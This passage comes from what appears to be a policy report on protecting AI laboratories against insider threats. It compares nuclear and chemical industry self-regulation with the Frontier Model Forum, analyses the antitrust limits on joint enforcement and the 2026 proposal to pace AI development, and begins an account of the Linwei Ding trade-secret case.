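The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, learned that operators there had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described what INPO had known in a letter to a committee of the company's directors. The company's president, Austin (1988), later forwarded the letter to the NRC.

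INPO's warnings had begun more than two years before the shutdown. After an evaluation in December 1984, its team told the company's two most senior executives that the plant was getting worse and that managers were unwilling to confront or correct their staff. A year later INPO gave Peach Bottom a 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive, James Everett, that standards there were "unacceptably low". He then sent a special letter because the company's managers had been so defensive. He also sent a small team back to check on progress and met Everett and Austin privately in Philadelphia. After another evaluation in October 1986, the rating improved slightly, to 4.

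The NRC noticed much the same problems. It criticised the plant's management in a June 1986 report, and in November its chairman met Everett privately to express concern. For most of this period the government also relied on persuasion, and had no more success than INPO.

Neither organisation discovered the sleeping operators itself. In late 1986 the company hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the shifts to make the operators more professional, which the operators resented. The engineers complained to the company's managers and, when that failed, told the NRC. According to a notice the NRC sent to other operating companies, it received the information on 24 March 1987. A week later it ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours; Unit 2 was already out of service for refuelling. The NRC explained in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric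 Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) that it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

INPO formed a panel of industry advisers to help with the recovery, but the company did not properly consult them before submitting its plan to the NRC. In September INPO evaluated the plant again and put it back in the lowest category. In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation. Pate telephoned Austin and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts, and Austin agreed to let one of INPO's managers read the records. They contained staff accounts of video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and of one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

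Pate wrote to the directors on 11 January 1988. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and objected that the company had removed operators and plant managers while apparently holding nobody at headquarters accountable. He wanted copies to go to the insurer, the plant's other owners, and the heads of the NRC. When Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January, he wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility. Austin resigned in February, and Everett retired early that spring.

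The shutdown required the state, because INPO could embarrass Everett but couldn't turn off a reactor. For more than two years he could put up with that while his company went on selling the plant's electricity. After March 1987 the company had to replace that electricity, and only the NRC could let the plant restart. NRC officials had also refused to accept that the problems were mainly the operators' fault. The directors therefore had a strong financial reason to act on Pate's letter, which they might well have ignored in 1986. Unit 2 did not restart until the spring of 1989.

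INPO's contacts with the insurer seem to have achieved little. The company had told INPO in November 1984 to send its evaluations to the insurer, so the insurer was entitled to see the poor ratings from then on. In theory, the insurer could have cancelled the policy, which might have closed the plant, but only because federal rules require reactor operators to carry property insurance.

The NRC could also punish individuals, because it licenses each reactor operator personally. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988), the agency proposed a fine of $1.25 million for the company and much smaller fines for many of the operators. A laboratory administrator who can open the model weights holds no comparable licence, so her employer can dismiss her but cannot bar her from the profession.

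### Federal rules for insiders at reactors

Peach Bottom concerned negligence, but federal law also governs insiders who might damage a reactor deliberately. Before someone can enter a plant's protected areas unescorted, the operator must investigate her background and arrange a psychological assessment, and she must give fingerprints for an FBI criminal-record check. Once she has access, her supervisors and colleagues must report behaviour that suggests she may have become a danger.

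The NRC considered relying on vetting guidelines that the industry had drafted, but in 1991 it adopted a binding rule instead. An operator that neglects the vetting risks a fine or the loss of its licence. Some of the vetting would also be impossible without the state, because a private employer cannot search the FBI's records without legal authority.

A 1979 case at the Surry plant in Virginia shows why an industry rating is not enough. Two trainee operators used their authorised access to pour caustic soda over dozens of new fuel assemblies, and said afterwards that they wanted to expose poor security. Their employer's standing among other chief executives was unlikely to influence people who acted, or claimed to act, from conviction. A Virginia court sentenced each to two years in prison. The following year Congress made sabotage of a nuclear facility a federal crime. The law also covers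 attempts and conspiracies, and the maximum sentence is now 20 years, or life if somebody dies.

So INPO never had to control malicious insiders alone. It could concentrate on training, supervision and maintenance because federal officials set the minimum rules for access, and police and prosecutors dealt with anyone who broke in or damaged a plant. AI laboratories could get some of the same help without a full regulatory regime. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving developers wider access to government programmes for vetting staff.

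### Responsible Care

The chemical industry also acted after a disaster, the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

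The programme had more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Its pollution code, for example, required companies to keep reducing waste but let each decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the assessments. One member of the association's board called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. The study followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. Members were mostly large companies and owned about a third of the plants.

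American factories above a certain size must report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. To combine 246 chemicals of very different toxicity, King and Lenox gave each pound of a chemical the weight

w = 1/R,

where R is the smallest accidental spill, in pounds, that a company has to report to the government. R is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, a common solvent. A plant that released ten pounds of arsenic would score 10, and it would have to release 50,000 pounds of the alcohol to get the same score.

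Big plants naturally release more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated how much a plant of a given size, in a given branch of the industry, would typically release in that year, and calculated

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

For example, a plant that scores 12 when similar plants score 10 has relative emissions of 2. If that figure falls to 1.5 the next year, the plant has improved by 0.5 compared with its peers. A firm's score is the average across its plants, weighted by plant size.

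Firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than comparable firms. In King and Lenox's main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was not statistically significant in a stricter test that controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, but that test could draw only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. It is therefore doubtful that the programme made members worse, but neither test gave any sign that it made them better.

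The industry as a whole did cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. King and Lenox acknowledge that members might have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. They also found that non-members began to improve faster after 1990, perhaps because campaigners and officials turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. It examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and controlled statistically for the kind of firm that chose to join. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year on average, so the increase equalled roughly four years of progress.

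Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents. Estimates for the same years suggest that it prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. Members may have taken accident prevention more seriously because an explosion can kill their own workers and destroy their equipment, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

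This would fit King and Lenox's explanation of the pollution results. Fishermen who limit their catch are protecting fish they need, whereas chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing its members' pollution. Membership could even help a polluter by making it look much like the other members.

### What outside certification changed

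The industry replied that researchers had studied an outdated programme. According to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 all members also had to obtain outside certification, so researchers can compare their plants before and after that requirement.

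Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared changes in emissions at members' plants with changes at other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. The findings are not entirely independent, because two of the researchers worked on both studies, and both studies could have missed a small benefit. Still, certification did not produce the large improvement its supporters might have expected.

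One likely reason is that certifiers examine a company's management system, as ISO 27001 auditors do. A company can have a well-documented procedure for reviewing its emissions and still release as much as before.

The trade association's own figures are mixed. In the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), members reported 45% lower emissions of sulphur oxides than in 2017 but 2% higher emissions of hazardous air pollutants. The number of plants reporting those pollutants rose by 14%, so the average reporting plant released about 11% less. Without comparable figures for non-members, we cannot tell how much the programme contributed to these changes.

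King and Lenox attribute INPO's better record partly to its small membership and the lack of competition between its members. They also credit the NRC, which they call, in Rees's phrase, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice disclosed an assessment to the NRC and that a shutdown followed in one case. At Peach Bottom, however, the shutdown came first, and more than nine months passed before Pate asked the company to give the NRC his letter.

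King later concluded in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes use the coercive power of non-governmental organisations or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance. Evidence since 2005 suggests that these checks do little by themselves.

### The Frontier Model Forum

AI laboratories already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a member must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The forum works on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems and the safety frameworks in which laboratories explain how they will manage severe risks.

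In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement among its members to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It published a progress update in February 2026 and later drafted a framework for dealing with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It invited public comments on the draft until 21 December 2026.

Sharing information could help laboratories detect insiders. If one laboratory learns that a spy got past its vetting with a false employment history, the others can check for the same trick. But nothing in the forum's published mission, workstreams or membership criteria gives it the power to inspect a laboratory's controls, rate them, or expel a member that neglects them. It has less authority here than Responsible Care had in 1989, when the association required its members to assess themselves and could in principle revoke their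 membership.

Like INPO, the forum has the advantage of a small membership. Its members may also have some stake in each other's security, since a disaster involving one laboratory's stolen model could lead governments to restrict them all. But they compete for customers and staff. A nuclear engineer could spend two weeks inspecting another company's reactor without learning anything that would hurt its sales, but OpenAI could hardly send an engineer to examine the computers that hold Anthropic's model weights. The forum would probably have to use independent inspectors. A laboratory that disliked their findings could leave the forum without losing a licence or any customers.

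### RAND's comparison of four arrangements

In their RAND study, Mitch and colleagues think an industry-led certification body could be built on the forum, though they think no existing organisation has the scale for the job. The table lists their ratings of the four arrangements, along with the developers each would cover and the heaviest sanction it could impose.

| Arrangement | Which developers it covers | Heaviest sanction | Security | Likely compliance |
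|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | All developers of high-risk models | Fines and a halt to training or release | High | High |
| Approval for use by federal agencies | Those that want federal business | Loss of the approval | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Those that volunteer | Loss of the certificate, with public disclosure | Medium-low | Medium-low |
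| Self-regulation with government help | Those that volunteer | None | Low | Low |

They give industry certification a low rating mainly because it would be voluntary. Race pressure, including the fear of losing ground to foreign developers, would discourage laboratories from joining, so the body might have to keep its standards lenient. Its main penalty would be to announce publicly that a member had failed, and that risk would deter some of the laboratories most in need of inspection.

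The electricity industry had a similar experience. After a blackout in 1965 cut off more than 30 million people, the industry developed voluntary reliability standards. Some companies did not fully follow them, and the industry body that ran the scheme, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, lobbied for legal powers. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. The industry still drafts the standards, but a federal agency approves them.

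In the government scheme that Mitch and colleagues imagine, a critical violation might cost a laboratory $10 million at first and $5 million for each further day. OpenAI's revenue was about $137 million a day in late 2026, so the daily fine would take less than 4% of it. The scheme would also cap the total, perhaps at 2% of annual revenue, or about $1 billion for OpenAI. A laboratory racing to finish a model might choose to pay these fines and carry on. The threat to stop its operations would probably matter more, as it did at Peach Bottom.

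Government enforcement can also weaken over time. The federal programme that protected high-risk chemical plants against theft and sabotage went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, and lost its legal authority when the statute expired in 2023. The office that enforces the privacy of American health records cut its investigative staff by 30% between 2010 and 2023, to as few as 60 people at one point, while breaches rose sharply. Mitch and colleagues could not find enough data on security outcomes to establish which existing regime protects best, so their high rating for government enforcement assumes officials would do the job properly.

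They also argue that industry-led schemes depend on powers that governments grant, citing the electricity grid and the payment card industry. The payment card example is less convincing. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can penalise a shop that neglects their security standards, or stop it from taking cards, through contracts with the banks that process its payments. This threat works because most shops cannot do without card payments. The networks rely on the courts to uphold those contracts, but they don't need a regulator to order the shop to comply.

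AI laboratories similarly depend on the companies that supply their computing power. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all belong to the Frontier Model Forum and rent computing power to other developers. Together they could refuse to serve a laboratory that failed an inspection, which would hurt it far more than losing a certificate. But they also invest in some laboratories and compete with others, so they might punish a rival for commercial reasons. Antitrust law also limits what competitors can agree to do to one another.

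## The 2026 proposal to pace AI development: antitrust limits on joint enforcement by laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that frontier laboratories slow down together, and asked the US government to relax antitrust law so that they could discuss it. Six days later, subscribers sued Anthropic and three competitors, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. The proposal concerned the speed of development rather than insider controls, but antitrust law also governs whether laboratories can share the names of thieves or jointly shut out a firm that leaves its model weights unguarded.

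### The essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued that AI systems were helping to build their successors faster than safety research could keep up, and cited the break-in at Hugging Face. The law firm Holland & Knight describes his proposal as three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do without waiting for others. Second, frontier companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. The third step would be a verified agreement that included undemocratic governments.

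The second step raises the antitrust problem. Companies might agree, for example, that a model able to exploit software flaws on its own must pass safety tests before anyone develops it further. They might also limit the computing power used in training or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that the government need not join the companies' talks but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

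Amodei wanted an agreement because of race pressure, since laboratories that all slow down together each roughly keep their place. An agreed pace would also make insider controls easier to enforce, because a laboratory could suspend a star researcher during an investigation without losing as much ground. Amodei thought regulating every American frontier company would work best, since regulation would also bind companies unwilling to cooperate, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

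Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

On 30 November Amodei announced a second essay, which proposed five principles for legislation, including a limit on how quickly AI systems improve themselves. He also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reproduces his post. A company can lawfully delay its own model without anyone's permission.

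### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to competitors taking a "shortcut" by agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own. As further evidence, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global slowdown.

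The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Public praise for a competitor's essay is weaker evidence than a private promise, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, because competitors often behave alike without one. The July statement may not help plaintiffs much either, because the Supreme Court has held since *Noerr* (1961) that competitors can jointly lobby for a law that restricts competition. The laboratories can therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a slowdown, even though it would be legally risky for them to agree to one among themselves.

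The AI subscribers must also show that an agreement harmed them. In a separate case, a federal judge dismissed claims by consumers who said that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had stifled innovation, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have existed. The subscribers would similarly have to show that they would have had better models sooner without the agreement.

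In October, the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate its case from the others and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the case, according to a report published on 16 November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*), but did not decide whether the companies had agreed to anything.

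The laboratories also face a lawsuit for developing AI too fast. In November, four advocacy groups asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.

### The response in Washington

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the large laboratories might be trying to keep smaller competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, he thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety, and he offered a meeting to anyone at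 a frontier laboratory with a concern.

Members of Congress and some smaller technology companies also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Their worry has some basis, because a rule Anthropic has already accepted becomes a commercial advantage once the state imposes it on competitors, as Il Foglio points out. A start-up with 20 employees would also find a demanding audit much harder to afford than a large laboratory would. Amodei could still be sincere, since a rule that benefits his company can also make the public safer.

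By October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They were asking for more than permission to hold certain conversations. The Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety in September, and in mid-November antitrust experts were still asking the agencies for guidance.

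### Why danger is a weak defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, meaning regardless of their actual effect. Price fixing is the best-known example, and a bare agreement to produce less is another.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which now usually has three stages. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by creating a product that none of them could make alone. The plaintiff can then win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

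How a court classifies an agreement often decides the case. Holland & Knight advises that courts would view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from joint spending on safety research by companies that each set their own timetable. A private plaintiff who wins receives three times the proven damages plus legal fees. The government can also prosecute serious violations as crimes, and executives can go to prison for up to ten years.

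Under *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the laboratories cannot answer an antitrust claim simply by arguing that racing is dangerous. The society's ethics code forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work that might cause buildings to collapse. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that the Sherman Act reflects Congress's assumption that competition produces better and safer goods, so anyone who thinks an industry is an exception has to persuade Congress. The justices added that exempting every potentially dangerous product would amount to repealing the statute.

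Amodei's case for pacing resembles the engineers' argument because he says that competition pushes companies to build powerful systems before they can make them safe. His evidence may be much better, but a court applying the 1978 decision would not weigh it. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court was equally strict with lawyers who refused new cases for poor defendants until Washington, D.C., raised their fees. It held that the boycott was illegal per se, even though better pay might well have produced better representation.

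Safety can still count under the rule of reason if it makes a product more attractive. Businesses might buy more AI services if they could rely on a common security test, and a court could treat that as a benefit to competition. This defence fits a vetting standard much better than it fits an agreement to delay models that customers want sooner.

### Boycotts, expulsions and rigged standards

Private enforcement often depends on several firms refusing to deal with someone. *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) concerned dress manufacturers who refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, ran tribunals with a right of appeal, and audited its members' books. It fined members who sold to a blacklisted shop. The guild thus answered all four questions about enforcement, including who would make sure members carried out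 the sanction.

The Supreme Court held the scheme illegal because it shut other firms out of the market and set up a private government with its own courts. The court said manufacturers could not combine to punish dress copying themselves, even if copying had been unlawful in every state. Laboratories that jointly boycotted a firm for using stolen weights would face the same objection, even though the theft is plainly a crime.

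The Supreme Court was more lenient toward private groups in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without notice or a hearing. The Court declined to treat the expulsion as illegal per se, because the cooperative might have needed such rules to run efficiently. To condemn it automatically, the Court would have required proof that the cooperative had market power or controlled something competitors needed. The expelled shop could still buy stationery elsewhere, but a start-up might have no comparable source of computing power if Microsoft, Amazon and Google together refused to supply it.

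A technical standard can also exclude a competitor. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose after steel companies tried to keep plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury awarded the plastic pipe's maker $3.8 million, before trebling. The Supreme Court rejected the steel companies' claim that they had only been lobbying governments, which routinely adopted the code as law. It accepted that safety standards can help buyers if the process stops people with a financial interest from rigging them.

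### What the law already protects

Woodward mentioned a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said companies could properly share technical information about cyber threats, such as the signature of a malicious program and ways to block it. The agencies distinguished this from sharing prices, costs or business plans. The statement does not cover the pace of AI development or the timing of releases.

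Congress went further in 2015 and exempted the sharing of cyber threat indicators from antitrust law. The 2015 law's definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control, so it probably covers many techniques an insider might use. Before sharing indicators, companies must remove personal information not directly related to the threat. Congress wrote the law to expire in September 2025 and then extended it for only months at a time, so it is an unreliable basis for a permanent arrangement.

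Companies that want a more specific answer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently plans to challenge the conduct they propose. In 2000 the department approved a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute to share cybersecurity information among energy companies, and the 2014 statement drew on that letter. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither a review letter nor an advisory opinion prevents customers or state governments from suing, though a judge may find the agency's reasoning persuasive.

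The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 protects bodies that write voluntary standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal. Courts must judge their standards work under the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government in time owes only actual damages instead of triple damages. The act does not protect the companies that take part, so a security institute could have some protection when writing a vetting standard that the laboratories voting on it would lack. Holland & Knight note that the related statute on joint research also offers only partial protection.

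Companies lost a more general source of advice in December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines, issued in 2000, included safety zones in which the agencies would ordinarily not challenge an agreement. One condition for joint research was that at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. An agreement among nearly all the leading American laboratories would have had difficulty meeting that condition, but a narrower project between two of them might have qualified. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies were working on new guidelines by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

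### Five agreements, from safest to riskiest

No court has ruled on any of the agreements below between AI laboratories, so the ratings are inferences from older cases.

| Agreement | Legal risk | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings about insider techniques | Low | Describe the method, and leave out pay, staffing and release plans |
| A common vetting standard | Low to moderate | An open, independent body writes it, and each laboratory still chooses whom to hire |
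| A shared list of dismissed staff | High if members agree not to hire anyone on it | A neutral body checks the facts and hears the employee, and each laboratory decides alone |
| Refusing to deal with a laboratory that fails an audit | High | Each supplier decides on its own whether to require an audit |
| An agreed pace of development | Highest | Each laboratory sets its own pace, or Congress limits them all |

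If one laboratory discovers that an administrator copied weights in small pieces disguised as backups, it can warn the others to look for the same pattern. The warning gives them no reason to raise prices or slow their research. It resembles the sharing that the 2014 statement describes, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about threats. The main danger is that an engineer explaining how the thief worked also reveals commercial plans, such as when the next model will be ready.

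Laboratories could agree on what a background check should include, much as more than 50 chemical companies share assessments and audits of their suppliers through a body called Together for Sustainability. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* cites that arrangement as an example of useful cooperation between competitors. The antitrust risk grows if the standard demands more than security requires. For example, a rule that every administrator must have worked for five years at a large laboratory would exclude many capable people and make it very hard for a start-up to qualify.

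If frontier laboratories jointly refused to hire anyone on a list of dismissed staff, dismissal would be much more costly for a thief. Suppose these laboratories pay an engineer $1 million a year more than she could earn elsewhere. At a discount rate of 10%, losing that extra pay permanently costs her $10 million. If another laboratory would hire her after six months, dismissal costs her only about $500,000. The joint refusal would therefore increase the penalty twentyfold, both for a thief and for someone wrongly accused.

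Silicon Valley companies have already faced antitrust suits over hiring agreements. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to cold-call one another's employees, and the companies settled. Employees then sued, and Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe agreed to pay $415 million to settle the claims of a class of about 64,000 workers. In 2016 the department announced that it would criminally prosecute no-poach agreements that weren't part of a legitimate collaboration between employers, but juries and judges acquitted the defendants in several of the cases that followed.

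Those companies had limited recruitment whether or not anyone had misbehaved, so a list confined to proven thieves would be easier to defend. The best precedent is a 1961 federal court ruling on basketball. The National Basketball Association had suspended Jack Molinas in 1954 for betting on his own team's games, and later refused to reinstate him. The court held that the league had acted reasonably, because gambling by players threatened public confidence in the sport. But Molinas had admitted to the bets, whereas an engineer dismissed for copying files may say that she was collecting evidence for a regulator.

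Richman discussed this conflict in *The Antitrust of Reputation Mechanisms* (2009). A trade that enforces honesty through reputation needs its members to jointly refuse to deal with cheats, yet antitrust law has traditionally condemned joint refusals to deal. He argued that condemning them automatically is a mistake if the law aims at economic efficiency, because joint punishment can deter misconduct that public courts cannot reach. On this view, the trade that the diamond dealers' private enforcement makes possible counts in its favor, even though the enforcement can look like a cartel.

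His argument is fairly persuasive for diamond brokers, whom courts can hardly deter from running off with the stones, but less so for laboratories. Several laboratory staff have left to warn the public about the industry, and a joint blacklist would let executives punish them. The diamond club's expulsion of Martin Rapaport over his price list shows how easily this could happen. Antitrust law protects such people, even when it also hinders the punishment of a thief.

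Supervision by a public regulator can reduce the antitrust risk of a shared record. When an American broker leaves his firm, the firm has 30 days to report the reason to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, and his next employer must check that report. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Courts usually give such supervised arrangements more leeway under antitrust law, but supervision isn't a complete defence. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members disconnect their telephone and wire links to two Texas dealers and would not tell the dealers why. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken antitrust law by denying the dealers a hearing.

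If the laboratories and their cloud suppliers refused to deal with a laboratory that failed an audit, they would be doing roughly what the fashion guild did, probably with more power over the market. Microsoft could decide by itself to require an independent security audit from any customer training a frontier model, and Amazon and Google could separately reach the same decision after reading the audit. But if the three agreed to cut off any customer that failed, a court might condemn the agreement per se. Separate decisions are a weaker sanction, because each supplier will worry that the customer will move to another.

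An agreement on the pace of development restricts competition directly, so it is the hardest to defend. If laboratories promised not to train above a certain amount of computing power until a certain date, customers would get less capable models than they otherwise would. The companies could argue that delay reduces the risk of catastrophe, but under *Professional Engineers* that judgement belongs to Congress. They might do better to present each checkpoint as a product safety standard written by an independent body, though a court would still ask whether the aim was to test models or to delay them.

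### Whether the laboratories need an exemption

Most of the antitrust specialists who have spoken publicly oppose a special exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that antitrust law does not forbid genuine cooperation on safety, so companies need no exemption for it. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

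The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from antitrust experts. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that agencies could legally balance lost competition against safety after *Professional Engineers*. This expert wanted guidance partly because it is easier to withdraw than a statute. At least one was open to an exemption, and warned of a slippery slope if companies coordinated explicitly without either an exemption or guidance.

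The argument for more legal protection is that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if the cost of a mistake is large enough. Let b be what a laboratory gains from an agreement, q the chance that it loses a lawsuit over it, and D the damage that the plaintiffs prove. Because the law triples that damage, a laboratory that considers only its own finances will join when

b > q × 3D.

If a court decided that an agreement had cost each of OpenAI's 100 million or so paying ChatGPT customers $10, the damages would be $1 billion, which antitrust law would triple to $3 billion. Each member of the conspiracy would be liable for the whole award and could not make the others contribute. A 1% chance of losing would therefore have an expected cost of $30 million, before lawyers' fees, so a shared vetting standard that saved OpenAI $5 million would not be worth the risk.

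That calculation exaggerates the problem for the safest agreements. A customer could hardly show that a warning about disguised backups had cost him $10, so both q and D would be tiny. Even with the same $3 billion award, a one-in-10,000 chance of losing would mean an expected cost of only $300,000. Guidance could lower the risk further and would give cautious lawyers something to show their executives. But no guidance would have stopped the subscribers who sued within a week of Amodei's essay, because only Congress can bar private lawsuits of that kind.

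Shared warnings and common vetting are the most useful agreements against ordinary insider theft, and they need the least legal protection. A prompt business review letter would probably be enough for both. Blacklists and boycotts impose heavier sanctions, but a blanket antitrust exemption for them would remove a protection that whistleblowers and small competitors need. A statute could instead allow a supervised body to keep verified records of security breaches, with a hearing for the accused and no entry for anyone whose only offence was to report danger to the authorities.

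Neither a letter nor a supervised register, however, would make it legally safe for laboratories to sign an agreement on the pace of development. In his second essay, Amodei calls for a statutory speed limit, which would remove most of the antitrust problem because companies obeying a law do not have to agree with one another to slow down. The limit would also bind laboratories that refused to cooperate, and the state could punish those that broke it.

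## The prosecutions of Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan: what criminal law adds

In 2026, federal prosecutors in San Francisco won a conviction against one AI engineer and charged another, under laws that Congress passed long before frontier models existed. Linwei Ding stole files from Google about the computers it uses to train its models. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, allegedly hid a recorder in a room where executives met. He has pleaded not guilty. In both cases the company noticed first, and the FBI intervened days before the man was due to fly abroad.

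### Ding's files

Google hired Ding in 2019. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account, and he continued for almost a year. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* puts the total at more than 2,000 pages. The files described Google's custom chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but the trade secrets did not include model weights. Meanwhile, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and founded another. He told investors in the company he founded that he could copy and modify Google's technology.

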